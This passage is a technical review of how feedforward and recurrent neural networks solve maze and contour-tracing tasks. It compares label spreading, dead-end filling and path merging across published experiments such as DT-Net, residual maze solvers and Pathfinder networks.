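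Ringel and de Bem report error relative to the share of mazes that are solvable, on a scale where the baseline is 50%. On 16×16 mazes, with 10,000 training examples and positive starting values for both filters, 3 of 7 runs reached about 9%, less than a fifth of the baseline error. In all three, activation spread outwards from the start through the open cells, as in the hand-set solution. The marked region had a checkerboard pattern instead of an even fill, and Ringel and de Bem attribute the remaining error to gaps in the pattern that sometimes fall on the end point. Paths longer than 16 steps may also account for some of it.

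The other results were much worse. When the starting values could also be negative, the error stayed at 44% or above in all 14 attempts, each of 500 passes through the data. On 32×32 mazes, Ringel and de Bem varied the starting values, the amount of data and the learning rate, but the network did not learn breadth-first search in any run.

These networks had learned a shortcut that ignores the starting point. A maze with many walls near its centre is less likely to be solvable, and in the 16×16 networks that correlation accounted for the whole improvement from 50% to 44%. Ringel and de Bem call such solutions "neglect minima", meaning weights at which training settles even though the network ignores an input it needs.

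They tried to remove the shortcut by choosing, for each maze, five starting points connected to the centre and five that were not, so that the maze alone gave no information about the answer. Networks of both sizes did no better than 50%. The networks had learned a bias b of about −10, with filter values of at most about 1. The slope of the sigmoid at an input of −10 is about 0.00005, so any influence of the start shrinks more than a thousandfold at each layer, and nothing usable is left after sixteen layers.

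### Why training ignores the starting point

Ringel and de Bem explain this by splitting the last layer's activations into two parts. One part depends on the starting point and has size α. The other depends only on the maze and has size β. In the rebalanced data the second part is pure noise. Compared with a network that always gives even odds, the training loss changes by roughly

β² − α,

leaving out constant factors. The first term is the penalty for confident guesses based on noise. Using the starting point lowers the loss only if α is larger than β².

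This is hard to achieve because the two kinds of information travel different distances. The maze image enters at every layer, including the last, while information about the start must pass through all of them. If activations influence each other over a typical distance of χ cells, then α is of order e^(−L/χ) and β is of order e^(−1/χ). For L = 16 and χ = 4, α is about 0.02 and β² is about 0.6. Strengthening the filters a little adds far more noise than signal, and training weakens them again. The barrier grows with L, which fits the failures at L = 32.

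The argument is a conjecture supported by numerical checks. Ringel and de Bem followed 100 random paths through the space of possible weights, from one of the networks that ignored the start to the checkerboard solution. Near that network, α never exceeded e^(−30) times β² on any path.

Feeding the maze to every layer makes the search rule very simple, but it also gives the final classifier direct access to the shortcut. That can't be the only cause of neglect, though, because a standard network that receives the image once can fail in a similar way. Bayo, Honecker and Römer (2023), in *The percolating cluster is invisible to image recognition with deep learning*, trained an 18-layer residual network to say whether a connected cluster spans a 100×100 random grid from one side to the other. It was right about 93% of the time, almost entirely by judging how many cells were occupied. At four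 densities just below the threshold, 492 of 4,000 test images contained a spanning cluster, and the network missed about 485 of them. It also missed unbroken straight lines that the researchers had drawn across sparser images.

With 18 layers for a grid 100 cells wide, a shortage of depth seems at least as likely a cause as the small local filters that Bayo and colleagues blame. The breadth-first network also has small filters, and it can follow a connection of any length if it has enough layers. Ye and colleagues proved a related result for simplified transformers, showing that training on graphs too large for the network's depth pushes it towards counting links.

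Later work overcame the depth limit by changing the training. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a maze planner in which each layer passes estimates of how good a position is from cells to their neighbours, starting at the goal. With 5,000 layers, it handled 100×100 mazes that take up to 1,800 steps. For a training maze whose shortest route had l steps, they applied the loss at regular intervals from layer l onwards and at the final layer, so mazes with short routes trained the early layers directly. This also trained the network to have its answer ready as soon as information moving one step per layer could have travelled the route. Their result shows that networks can be trained to spread information through thousands of layers, but it is poor evidence that they would learn this timing without such a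 loss.

### Shared kernels and a fresh copy of the maze

How far the results of the three successful runs apply to deep networks in general depends on whether all layers use the same filters, which the paper doesn't state explicitly. They almost certainly do. In the equations, H has a layer index but K_hot, K and b do not, the stability analysis refers to repeated actions of the convolutional layer, and an appendix specifies a whole network by a single K_hot, K and b. If so, the stack has only 11 trainable numbers below the final classifier, nine in K_hot plus K and b.

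Because its layers share filters, this feedforward network is a recurrent network run for 16 steps. The design forces every layer to perform the same operation, so the experiment cannot show whether layers with separately trained filters would learn the same rule.

The design also rules out most alternatives to spreading. The starting point enters only through H_0, and each layer has one number per cell and a 3×3 filter to pass it on, so any network of this form that makes good use of the starting point has to move something outwards from it, cell by cell. Repeating the maze image at each layer also helps, because the activations never have to store the walls. An ordinary residual network trained on mazes receives the image only once and must carry both the walls and the mark through every later layer, in channels that any of those layers can overwrite.

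Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) loosened some of these restrictions in *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*. They also hand-coded a breadth-first search with a plus-shaped filter and the maze supplied at every layer, but their search spread from both ends and then traced the shortest route back from the meeting point. They then trained networks with dozens of channels per cell on the same kind of task. The best network was trained on mazes that an evolutionary algorithm kept making harder. It marked the route perfectly in about 99% of new 16×16 mazes, though the average route was only about nine cells long.

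Although their design suits breadth-first search very well, the trained networks learned a looser version of it and did not reproduce the hand-coded procedure. Activation spread from both ends but weakened as it went. The cells that linked the two ends then grew stronger while the rest faded.

Earle and colleagues also compared networks that share filters across layers with networks that have separate filters at each layer, training both on ordinary random mazes. The best version of each solved about 97% of the 16×16 mazes, with roughly 22,000 parameters when shared and 5.5 million when separate. Both were erratic, and at some network sizes the average was well below 97% and results varied very widely between runs. On 32×32 mazes, the best shared version was somewhat more accurate, at 89% against 82%. Separate layers can therefore learn to solve these mazes about as well as shared ones, but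 similar scores on short routes don't show whether each separate layer learned the same step.

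## Residual maze solvers with shared and separate weights

Schwarzschild and colleagues also compared shared with separate weights, on mazes that allow much longer routes than the nine-cell average in Earle and colleagues' tests. Schwarzschild (2023) describes a 9×9 maze in *Deep Thinking Systems* as a grid of 25 rooms, five to a side, where the cells between neighbouring rooms are either openings or walls. A route that visited every room would be 48 steps long in a 9×9 maze and 96 in a 13×13 maze.

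### One block repeated, or up to ten blocks in a row

All the networks have one convolutional layer at the start and three at the end, with residual blocks of four layers in between. The recurrent version applies a single block repeatedly, and the feedforward version stacks distinct blocks. With one to ten blocks, the effective depth is 8 to 44 layers. Each block has 128 channels and about 590,000 weights, so at depth 44 the feedforward network has about 5.9 million weights and the recurrent one about 0.6 million.

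For each maze size, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 mazes and tested them on 10,000 others. Deeper networks generally solved more mazes, and larger mazes were harder at a given depth. Networks with shared weights and networks with separate weights performed almost equally well.

They then repeated the experiment on small mazes with dilated filters. A dilated 3×3 filter still has nine weights, but it applies them to pixels with gaps in between, so it covers a wider patch. These networks solved the following percentages of small mazes:

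| Effective depth | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 75.07 | 90.41 | 94.70 | 95.19 |
| Separate weights | 75.59 | 90.58 | 93.84 | 95.00 |

At depth 8, both versions have one block and use it once, so they are the same network and the half-point difference between them is due to chance. The differences at the other depths are similar in size, between 0.2 and 0.9 points.

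Running a shared block more times adds no parameters, yet it raises accuracy as much as adding blocks with separate weights. The benefit of depth must therefore come from the extra layers of computation or the larger receptive field they create, rather than from extra parameters.

### Accuracy beyond a full receptive field

Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that a larger receptive field can't fully explain why deeper networks solve mazes more accurately. By their count, eight 3×3 convolutions cover a small maze and 12 cover a large one, so further layers should not help if depth only extended coverage. But accuracy keeps rising beyond depth 20 on all three maze sizes.

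The counts of eight and 12 are right if each cell is one pixel wide, but according to Schwarzschild, the dataset draws each cell as 2×2 pixels. Small mazes are then 18 pixels wide and large ones 26, so it takes 17 layers in a small maze and 25 in a large one for a pixel in one corner to depend on the opposite corner. A rise beyond depth 20 still supports the argument in the case of small mazes, but for large mazes only a rise beyond depth 25 does.

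Another weakness is that a pixel at the edge of the receptive field has very little influence on the output. By Luo and colleagues' formula, influence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 3.4 pixels after 17 layers and 5.4 after 44. Adding layers after the receptive field covers the maze therefore still makes distant walls easier to detect, and that alone could raise accuracy.

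The dilated networks are better evidence. If their filters sample every second pixel, nine layers are enough to cover a small maze. Accuracy still rises by 4.3 points with shared weights and 3.3 with separate weights from depth 12 to depth 16, and by another 0.5 and 1.2 points, respectively, from depth 16 to depth 20. Distant pixels still gain influence as depth increases, but the networks' receptive fields already covered the whole maze.

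Solving these mazes, then, probably takes a sequence of operations. Spreading a label one step per layer would fit this, but so would dead-end filling, which needs more layers when the side branches are longer. Path merging would also fit, since it needs more layers for longer routes, though far fewer than spreading a label does.

A more specific test would sort the mazes by route length. A network that spreads a label at a fixed speed should solve nearly every maze whose route is short enough for its depth and fail on nearly every longer one. Each added block should raise the cut-off by the same number of steps. If the network instead fills in dead ends, the length of the longest side branch should predict failures better than route length does. Schwarzschild and colleagues report accuracy by maze size, which doesn't separate the two lengths.

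### What the dilated filters imply about speed

Dilated filters improved accuracy at the same depth. This is evidence against the idea that the networks need a fixed number of one-pixel steps regardless of filter shape, but it is compatible with label spreading in general.

Suppose again that the filters are dilated to sample every second pixel. Because cells are two pixels wide, each filter then reads the same position in the neighbouring cells. The label spreads by the same update rule as before, but crosses a cell in one layer instead of two. Dilation would also double the speed of dead-end filling, or of any other method that passes information between neighbours, so we can't tell from the improvement which method the network uses.

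*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* reports a similar effect on a simpler task. The network reads a string of ones and zeros and must output, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, so the last answer depends on the first digit. Networks with ordinary filters needed at least as many layers as there were digits. Networks with dilated filters, which reach further, needed fewer, so a filter's reach evidently affects how many layers a task takes.

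The accuracy at depth 8 gives a rough check on how fast a label would have to spread. To mark a route, a network that spreads a label from the start must carry it to the exit and then trace the route back. If it moves one cell per layer in both directions, without cutting corners, eight layers are enough only when the exit is within two rooms of the start. The generator picks the start and exit rooms at random, and only 34% of pairs would be that close even if no wall ever forced a detour. The dilated networks solved about 75% of the mazes.

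Spreading from both ends and tracing back from the meeting point would extend the range to four rooms. That would cover 77% of pairs if there were no detours, but these mazes have many. If the filters do sample every second pixel, at least some of the networks' solutions must come from a method faster than spreading one cell at a time. The networks might cut corners at bends, fill dead ends, or predict parts of the route from the local pattern of walls.

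### Equal scores on small mazes, unequal scores on large ones

Each of these mazes has exactly one correct answer, so two networks that both solve a maze must produce the same output. If one network solves 95.19% of the test mazes and the other solves 95.00%, they agree on at least 90% of the mazes, even if one spreads a label along the path and the other fills dead ends.

Earle and colleagues also trained networks without convolutions, in which every unit in a layer can draw on the whole maze. These networks often marked many of the right cells but left gaps in the route. A network that carries a mark from cell to cell should rarely leave such gaps. The networks without convolutions also did far worse on new mazes than on the training set. Earle and colleagues suggest that these networks were memorising routes relative to the whole maze.

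Unfamiliar mazes can also reveal differences that familiar ones hide. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, the researchers trained both versions on small mazes and tested them on large ones without adding any layers. They solved the following percentages:

| Effective depth | 20 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filters, shared weights | 12.7 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 |
| Ordinary filters, separate weights | 7.9 | 12.4 | 14.7 | 17.7 |
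| Dilated filters, shared weights | 33.6 | 40.5 | 33.9 | 50.5 |
| Dilated filters, separate weights | 19.7 | 21.6 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

In the earlier experiment, the recurrent and feedforward versions with dilated filters at depth 20 both solved about 95% of small mazes. On large mazes, the recurrent version solved 34% and the feedforward version 20%, so the two versions do not compute the same function.

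The paper's explanation is that feedforward networks rely on layer-specific behaviour that cannot be repeated to solve harder problems. That may well be true, but it doesn't obviously explain this table, because neither version ran extra layers. The layers with separate weights could have learned either a less exact form of the same procedure or a different one. Such layers can handle large mazes, since feedforward networks trained on large mazes solved more than 97% of them, as did recurrent networks.

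Sorting by route length would also help, because some large mazes have short routes. A network that had learned to spread a label exactly should solve those as reliably as it solves small mazes.

### Layer comparisons on photographs

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* examines the internal workings of image classifiers, but Schwarzschild and colleagues did not apply the same methods to the maze solvers.

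Linear classifiers were trained on the output of each residual block to name the object in photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-category set of small images. In 19-layer networks, test accuracy after each of the four blocks in turn was 81.6%, 86.9%, 89.8% and 90.6% with separate weights, and 82.3%, 87.5%, 89.4% and 90.3% with shared weights. The categories evidently become easier to separate at about the same rate in both versions.

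They also compared activations directly, with a similarity score from 0 to 1. An eight-layer feedforward network scored 0.843 against its recurrent counterpart and 0.819 against a four-layer feedforward network. This difference is small, so it is weak support for claiming that depth matters more than weight sharing.

Finally, they generated images that strongly activate individual filters. In both versions, the images showed edges and textures at early layers and more complex patterns at later ones. In the recurrent networks, the same filter responded to simple patterns on early passes and complex ones on later passes, because its input had changed. Identical weights therefore don't guarantee that every pass does the same job. A maze network with shared weights could use its first few passes to find walls and later ones to follow corridors.

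None of these results shows whether a label spreads along the path layer by layer. A photograph classifier can improve from block to block without spreading a label across the image. The equivalent experiment on the maze solvers would use a probe after each block to find the layer at which the label reaches each cell. If the label spread from the start at one pixel per layer, it would advance two cells per block. It would reach a cell 12 steps from the start through the maze at around the sixth block, even if that cell were beside the start on the other side of a wall.

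### Later readings of maze solvers

Later work has examined the activations of several networks that solve mazes without recurrent connections, but most of it did not look for a label advancing along the path. Knutson and colleagues included a 30-layer feedforward network in their accuracy comparisons and point out that matching an algorithm's outputs is weaker evidence than matching its successive steps.

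*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a convolutional network that moves a mouse through a maze towards cheese. The researchers found eleven channels about halfway through the network that track the cheese's location. They replaced these channels' activations with activations from another maze and checked the network's preferred move at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to its usual location in training. The preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The goal's location therefore affects the choice of route, but this experiment doesn't show how later layers connect the goal to the mouse.

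Researchers have also studied transformers that receive a maze as a list of connections between cells. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) trained linear probes at every layer to detect walls, and reconstructed mazes from the activations at a single position in layer 2. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) found internal features that each represent one connection. A network needs this kind of map for almost any route-finding method, including label spreading, dead-end filling and path merging.

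In the closest test so far, Bush and colleagues trained a residual network without recurrence to play Sokoban and used probes to read its planned box movements at each layer. The probes became more accurate from layer to layer. In pictures of the first ten layers at the first move of four games, the plan took shape gradually and seemed to grow from both ends, much as it did in their recurrent network.

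This is the best available evidence that layers with separate weights can learn to build a route step by step, though Bush and colleagues call it preliminary. Probe accuracy would also rise if each layer simply took in more of the board, and four games are too few to separate path distance from straight-line distance. In Sokoban, unlike in a maze, pushing a box can block the way, so the network has to judge both whether two squares are connected and whether a plan will work.

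## Recurrent maze solvers that fill dead ends

The recurrent maze solver that researchers have studied most closely seems to work mainly by eliminating dead ends. Recurrent networks are a useful comparison for feedforward maze solvers because they repeat one operation by design, so they should show label spreading if repetition naturally led to it.

### DT-Net

The recurrent networks in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* could solve larger mazes than they were trained on if they ran for longer. When trained with 20 iterations on 9×9 mazes, they solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and five extra iterations raised this to over 70%. But with many more iterations, their answers became much worse. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem overthinking and introduces DT-Net, an improved network with two changes to prevent it.

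Like its predecessors, DT-Net runs a single block of four layers repeatedly. The first change, called recall, feeds the maze image into the block at every iteration, so the network always has access to the wall positions. Ringel and de Bem's breadth-first network also received the maze at every layer.

The second change is to the training. The training program runs the block a random number of times, then runs it a further random number of times from the result, up to 30 iterations in total. It adjusts the weights using only the later iterations. The block therefore has to improve a partial solution regardless of how many iterations came before, which makes it less likely to learn an operation that works only on, say, the fifth iteration.

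DT-Net trained only on 9×9 mazes, but Bansal and colleagues report high success rates on mazes as large as 201×201. Schwarzschild shows an 801×801 maze that such a network solved in 10,000 iterations. The operation DT-Net learned therefore keeps working when repeated thousands of times.

### Dead-end filling on a small maze

The maze below shows the order in which dead-end filling removes cells with only one open neighbour. S is the start, G is the goal, # is a wall and a dot is a cell on the route. Each digit gives the pass that removes that cell.

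```
#########
##1######
##2######
#S.....G#
####5####
###14321#
#########
```

The first pass deletes the three cells that start with only one open neighbour: the top of the upper branch and the two ends of the lower one. The junction in the lower branch, marked 4, then has two open neighbours, so it stays until the arm to its right is gone. After five passes, only the route remains.

Dead-end filling deletes the lower branch starting from its far right-hand end. A label spreading from S would move through the branch in the opposite direction, reaching the cell marked 5 after four steps and the far end after eight.

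Now suppose the wall cell directly below G is open. The lower branch becomes a second way to the goal, taking seven steps from the point where it leaves the route, compared with three along the top. Dead-end filling deletes the upper branch and the single cell at the left of the lower branch, then stops because every other cell has at least two open neighbours. It leaves both ways to the goal, whereas breadth-first search would find the shorter one.

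### Marks from dead ends, start and goal

A DT-Net that had also trained only on 9×9 mazes seems to follow a slightly more elaborate procedure, judging by plots of its output after each of 40 iterations on a 33×33 maze. In the plots, dark marks (off the route) spread from the dead ends, and bright marks (on the route) spread from the start and the goal. A junction stays unmarked until marks have arrived along all but one of its corridors. It then turns dark if all those marks are dark and bright if any is bright, and the mark continues into the remaining corridor.

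The table applies this rule to the five route cells between S and G in the small maze. It assumes that S and G have bright marks from the start and that marks move one cell per pass. The numbers show when each cell is first marked as on the route.

| | 1 step from S | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading from the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Spreading from both ends | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
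| Spreading from both ends, held up at junctions | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The cell next to the start isn't marked until the third pass because the two-cell branch above it must fill first. The bright marks move along the route from both ends, but their timing depends on the length of the side branches as well as path distance. Plotting arrival times against path distance alone would leave a lot of variation unexplained.

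This description comes from looking at plots for one maze, so it is fairly weak evidence. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* gives a simpler account of a recurrent convolutional network trained on maze images, in which each iteration discards cells with only one remaining neighbour. However, an iteration need not correspond to exactly one pass of the algorithm, because a block of four layers can move a mark at least two cells.

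The predecessor without recall produced outputs that look somewhat different. In an example from Schwarzschild, the output at the fourth iteration showed two routes leading away from the red square at the goal. The network then strengthened one route and erased the other, and its answer was correct at the seventh iteration. By the ninth, a few pixels had flipped. The network may have spread a label from the goal and then pruned it, or it may have filled dead ends in a maze where the last branch to disappear happened to join the route near the goal.

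### Agreement on 143,000 mazes

Knutson and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They wrote a dead-end-filling program and compared its final answers with those of Bansal and colleagues' trained DT-Net on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The answers matched on 98.8% of the mazes.

All correct solvers give the same answer on a maze without loops, so mazes with loops are much more informative about DT-Net's method. DT-Net was trained on mazes without loops, and when tested on mazes with loops, it left the loops in its answer, just as dead-end filling does. A network using an unrelated method would be very unlikely to make the same mistakes pixel for pixel. Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations did not improve its accuracy on these mazes, which is also consistent with dead-end filling, since that process stops once the dead ends are gone.

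But DT-Net departs from dead-end filling when the start has more than one open neighbour, which never happened in its training mazes. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to be anywhere, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72, and it was lower the more open neighbours the start had. Some of these starts were still dead ends, which DT-Net handles reliably, so its accuracy on the others must have been below 0.72. Dead-end filling would solve all of these mazes, because it never deletes the start.

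Knutson and colleagues note that the mistakes were often in the start cell or right next to it, although some answers lacked large parts of the route. The share of failures stayed roughly the same as mazes got larger. Larger mazes contain more corridors, so they should cause more failures if the network had trouble filling corridors. The problem is therefore probably in how the network treats the start, and it may still fill dead ends correctly elsewhere.

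The researchers also tested PI-Net, an implicit recurrent network that searches for a state its own update leaves unchanged. With unrestricted starts, its accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell only to 0.94. Its answers usually resembled those of dead-end filling but often lacked stretches of corridor, so exact agreement was low. Two recurrent networks trained on the same mazes can therefore differ in how closely they follow the algorithm.

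### A hidden state that keeps changing

A recurrent network's hidden state is the set of activations it passes from one iteration to the next. Bansal and colleagues describe their networks as converging to a fixed point, where further iterations change nothing. Knutson and colleagues checked this by tracking DT-Net's hidden state from iteration 3,001 to 3,400 on 100 mazes of each size.

DT-Net's hidden state eventually alternated between two points in most mazes: 79 of 100 at size 9×9, 95 at 29×29 and all 100 at 39×39. It settled at a single point in 15 of the smallest mazes and in none of the larger ones. DT-Net still solved every maze in these tests. PI-Net always settled, but it made more mistakes on very large mazes.

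The hidden state keeps alternating after the dead ends are gone, so it must contain something besides which cells are still open, and the final layers must ignore it. The alternation also complicates comparisons between layers. If DT-Net were unrolled into a deep stack, the activations of neighbouring blocks could differ indefinitely even though every block had the same weights and the answer no longer changed.

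### Matching the answers and matching the steps

Knutson and colleagues say that DT-Net "emulates" dead-end filling, by which they mean that their outputs agree. This is a weaker claim than saying that their successive steps agree.

This distinction matters for dead-end filling because the order of deletion does not affect the final answer. The version described above deletes all current dead ends at once and clears the small maze in five passes. The rule that Hoover and colleagues trained on solved mazes deletes one randomly chosen dead-end cell at a time, so it would need eight moves. A network that recognised whole branches could delete them in a single step. All three would give the same answer on every maze, including the same mistakes on mazes with loops, so we cannot distinguish them by comparing their outputs.

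To show that DT-Net follows the algorithm's steps, researchers would need to compare, on many mazes, the cells it has ruled out after each iteration with those the algorithm has deleted by the corresponding pass. Knutson and colleagues say that *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (Schwarzschild and others, 2023) provides some evidence of this step-by-step agreement. The plots of the 33×33 maze also suggest it, but they cover only one example.

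*When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* (2026) describes recurrent convolutional networks trained to follow explicit search strategies based on classical algorithms. The networks reproduced these strategies at test time, but they generalised less well than networks trained only on the final answer, and their performance collapsed on mazes with a different topology, or pattern of connections. Recurrent networks can therefore learn other search procedures when they are trained on the individual steps, but what they learn may be an imitation that works only on the type of maze used in training.

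### A feedforward network with 30 layers

Knutson and colleagues also trained FF-Net, a feedforward convolutional network with 30 layers, each with its own weights. It has 8.89 million parameters, compared with DT-Net's 0.78 million. They trained it alongside new copies of DT-Net and a simpler implicit network called IT-Net, all on 9×9 mazes.

Some training sets also had loops, made by removing each remaining wall between neighbouring rooms with a fixed probability. The 25 rooms of a 9×9 maze have 40 possible connections, of which 24 are open in a maze without loops. That leaves 16 walls, so even a removal probability of 1% puts at least one loop in about 15% of the mazes.

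This small change made DT-Net much more accurate on mazes with loops. Knutson and colleagues suggest that the network may have switched to a different class of algorithm, but they couldn't identify one. Adding more loops to the training mazes raised overall accuracy further but made the networks worse at solving mazes larger than those in training. DT-Net therefore seems to learn dead-end filling when leaving loops in place causes no errors in training, and a recurrent design alone is not enough to produce it.

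The results for FF-Net are less informative. Knutson and colleagues present its accuracy and its agreement with dead-end filling as heat maps and give no numbers for FF-Net in their discussion. They report that, after training on mazes without loops, IT-Net handled loops better than FF-Net or DT-Net. They found no clear-cut evidence of a particular algorithm in any network they trained themselves, including FF-Net.

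### Other orders of computation

DT-Net is strong evidence that a network can repeat one operation without spreading a label steadily outward from the start. So a feedforward network that shows no such spread could still be an unrolled recurrence. In other recurrent designs, the order of computation depends even less on where the start is.

Matlock, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning long-range information in undirected graphs with wave networks*, treated every pixel of a maze image as a node connected to its neighbours. On each pass, information travels from the centre of the image to the edges and back, and walls do not block it. One version of the network, with only 1,661 parameters, uses the same weights on every pass and runs more passes on larger images.

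Over successive passes, this network removed off-route cells from its output until only the route remained. Matlock and colleagues call this progressive erasing, but they don't say whether it starts at the tips of the dead ends. Each pass contains a moving front, but it begins at the centre of the image regardless of where the maze's start is. A single pass can also carry information across the whole image, so the time distant information takes to arrive can't fully explain why the network needs several passes.

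On an easier version of the task, where the network received the corridors as a graph without loops, it needed only one trip out and back to find the route. It could do this by counting how many of the two endpoints lie at or beyond each node, as seen from the centre. A node with exactly one is on the route, and so is the node where the paths from the two endpoints towards the centre meet. Matlock and colleagues do not show that the network used this method, but it would solve the task without spreading a label from the start or filling dead ends.

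Hoover and colleagues built a recurrent model in which a front does spread in order of path distance. Their 18-parameter rule for dead-end filling solved none of the test mazes in Maze-Hard, a collection of 30×30 mazes with loops. They therefore added a hidden layer that stores one number, z, for each open cell. Every update replaces these numbers according to

z_i ← (sum of z over the open neighbours of cell i + g_i) / m,

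where g_i is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and m is a learned number greater than 4. If every z starts at zero, the goal becomes nonzero after one update, its neighbours after two, and a cell at path distance d after d + 1.

The front is exact, but its values can be very small. In a corridor with m = 5, the value on arrival is 0.2 at the goal, 0.04 one step away and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ at 20 steps. A linear probe that read z directly could easily miss the front at long distances. The model can still use such small values because it compares each cell's value with its neighbours' values, so only the ratios matter.

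Once the hidden layer has settled, these comparisons link each cell to a neighbour closer to the goal, and the links form a tree. A second series of updates then starts with every cell open and prunes the tree from its tips until only the route is left. The model has 29 parameters in total and solved 999 of the 1,000 test mazes. In the other maze, it failed to remove a six-cell dead end next to the route.

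Even here, the front starts at the goal, and the model finds the route by removing dead ends. Hoover and colleagues also chose the form of the hidden layer's update and used training only to set its parameters. Their result shows that spreading and pruning work well together, but it is not evidence that a network would learn to combine them through training alone.

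## Residual networks and vision encoders on contour images

Label spreading works on both versions of Pathfinder, but dead-end filling would work only on the yes-or-no version. Although dashed contours have no side branches, dead-end filling would erase each one inwards from any end without a circle, leaving only a contour with circles at both ends. In the other version, the network has to label every pixel of the target contour, and a single white dot marks that contour. Dead-end filling would erase the target too, starting from its unmarked end.

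Recurrent networks trained on the labelling version appear to spread a label along the contour. Feedforward networks can also solve Pathfinder, but nearly everything published about this concerns their accuracy.

### Recurrence and efficiency

Linsley and colleagues introduced Pathfinder in 2018 to show that feedforward networks learn long-range connections inefficiently. They used a million images for each contour length and compared their recurrent network with 15 shallow feedforward networks. Networks with one feature-extraction layer did no better than chance on contours of 9 or 14 dashes. With three such layers, all but the network with the smallest filters could handle 9-dash contours. With five layers, only the network with the largest filters, 20 pixels wide, came close to solving the 14-dash task. A limited receptive field would produce this pattern whatever algorithm the networks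 had learned.

Linsley and colleagues also trained standard residual networks with 18, 50 and 152 layers. Only the deepest solved the task, with nearly 1,000 times as many parameters as the recurrent network. Three feedforward networks designed to label pixels also succeeded, with 200 to 400 times as many parameters as the recurrent network. So feedforward networks could solve Pathfinder from the start, and the argument for recurrence was its efficiency. Linsley and colleagues describe feedforward networks as tending towards brute force on such tasks, but they measured only accuracy, learning speed and parameter counts.

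The 18-layer network's failure seems more likely to come from a problem with training than from a small receptive field. In the standard design, its receptive field is 435 pixels wide, almost three times the width of the image, so it covers the whole contour. Lüddecke and Ecker (2020) provide some support for the training explanation in *CNNs Efficiently Learn Long-Range Dependencies*, where a narrow residual network with few parameters matched the recurrent networks of Kim and colleagues on both Pathfinder and cABC, the task with overlapping letters.

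This weakens much of the efficiency argument. It doesn't settle which mechanism the networks use, except that plain label spreading alone can't explain the results on cABC.

### Tracing one step at a time

In 2020, Linsley and colleagues trained recurrent networks to label target contours of 14, 20 or 25 dashes. The network's last stage, the readout, predicts each pixel's label from the hidden state at that pixel alone, so it can't do any tracing itself. The researchers applied it to the hidden state after every step instead of only the last. In their example images, the labelled part of the contour grows from step to step until it covers the target at step six.

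The readout was trained only on final states but also works at earlier steps, which suggests that the label has the same format throughout. This is likely when the steps share weights, whereas separately trained layers could each encode the label in different channels.

Linsley and colleagues explain that each step applies two 15-pixel filters in succession, one to suppress activity and one to excite it. A label can therefore travel up to 14 pixels per step, or 84 pixels in six. Six steps were enough for paths of 14 dashes, but networks limited to six did poorly on paths of 20 and 25. Memory limited the number of steps because the usual training method stores the activations of every step. The researchers used a new method that avoids this to train networks that run for 80 steps, which scored above 0.90 for overlap with the correct pixels at all three lengths.

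A network with 3-pixel filters and 300 steps did nearly as well on 14 dashes as one with 15-pixel filters and six steps. As with the dilated filters in the maze solvers, this trade-off between filter reach and number of steps is consistent with label spreading, but other mechanisms could also explain it. The researchers chose 300 steps for training, and the network may have needed far fewer.

When the six-step network ran to step 40, its labelling deteriorated, much as the early recurrent maze solvers' answers did. A penalty that encourages the hidden state to settle prevented this and also improved accuracy on contours longer than those in training.

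Linsley and colleagues saw something similar in photographs. They added a recurrent layer to a network that outlines objects and ran it for 20 steps. It gradually filled in each object, although nothing in the training required it to, and the pictures look much like those from a program written to fill objects in. For both contours and photographs, the evidence for spreading is mostly visual. It is still fairly good evidence, because with a per-pixel readout the label is unlikely to be anywhere other than where it appears. A plot of arrival step against path distance would strengthen the evidence.

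### Obstacles in a feedforward network

No published study seems to have checked whether a label spreads along the contour layer by layer in a feedforward network trained on Pathfinder or cABC. The 2020 control network from Linsley and colleagues, which has separate weights at each of its six steps, would be the easiest to test first because it keeps a prediction for every pixel and would need only a new readout for each step. They report only its final score.

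Networks trained on the yes-or-no version are harder to interpret. They only have to output one bit, so training does not reward marking the contour anywhere, and a network could trace most of it while discarding each part as soon as the next is done. The two circles also look the same, so neither is a designated start, and a label could spread from either or both.

Downsampling causes more trouble, because a standard residual network repeatedly halves the resolution of its activations, so each location in a later layer covers a larger square of the image. The table shows the effect on a 150-pixel Pathfinder image in ResNet-18, the standard 18-layer design, which has eight residual blocks of two layers each. The last column gives the farthest that information from a circle could have travelled in a straight line, given the filter sizes.

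| Block | Locations across the image | Pixels per location | Farthest reach in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 38 | 4 | 21 |
| 3 | 19 | 8 | 33 |
| 4 | 19 | 8 | 49 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 73 |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 105 |
| 7 | 5 | 32 | 153 |
| 8 | 5 | 32 | 217 |

If a dash and the gap after it take up 8 pixels, a fairly straight contour of 14 dashes is about 112 pixels long. Labels spreading from both circles would each have to travel about 56 pixels to meet. They can't meet before block 5, where each location covers a square 16 pixels wide. Such a square can easily contain dashes from two contours, and a single mark for the square doesn't identify which contour it belongs to. The network could distinguish the contours by using different channels for different positions or orientations within the square, but then the mark would no longer be one number that means the same thing everywhere.

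The table also shows that the reach grows by a factor of roughly one and a half with each block. A label that moved as fast as the filters allow would therefore speed up, making label spreading hard to distinguish from path merging. Training a residual network that keeps the full resolution throughout, as the maze solvers do, would be better for this purpose.

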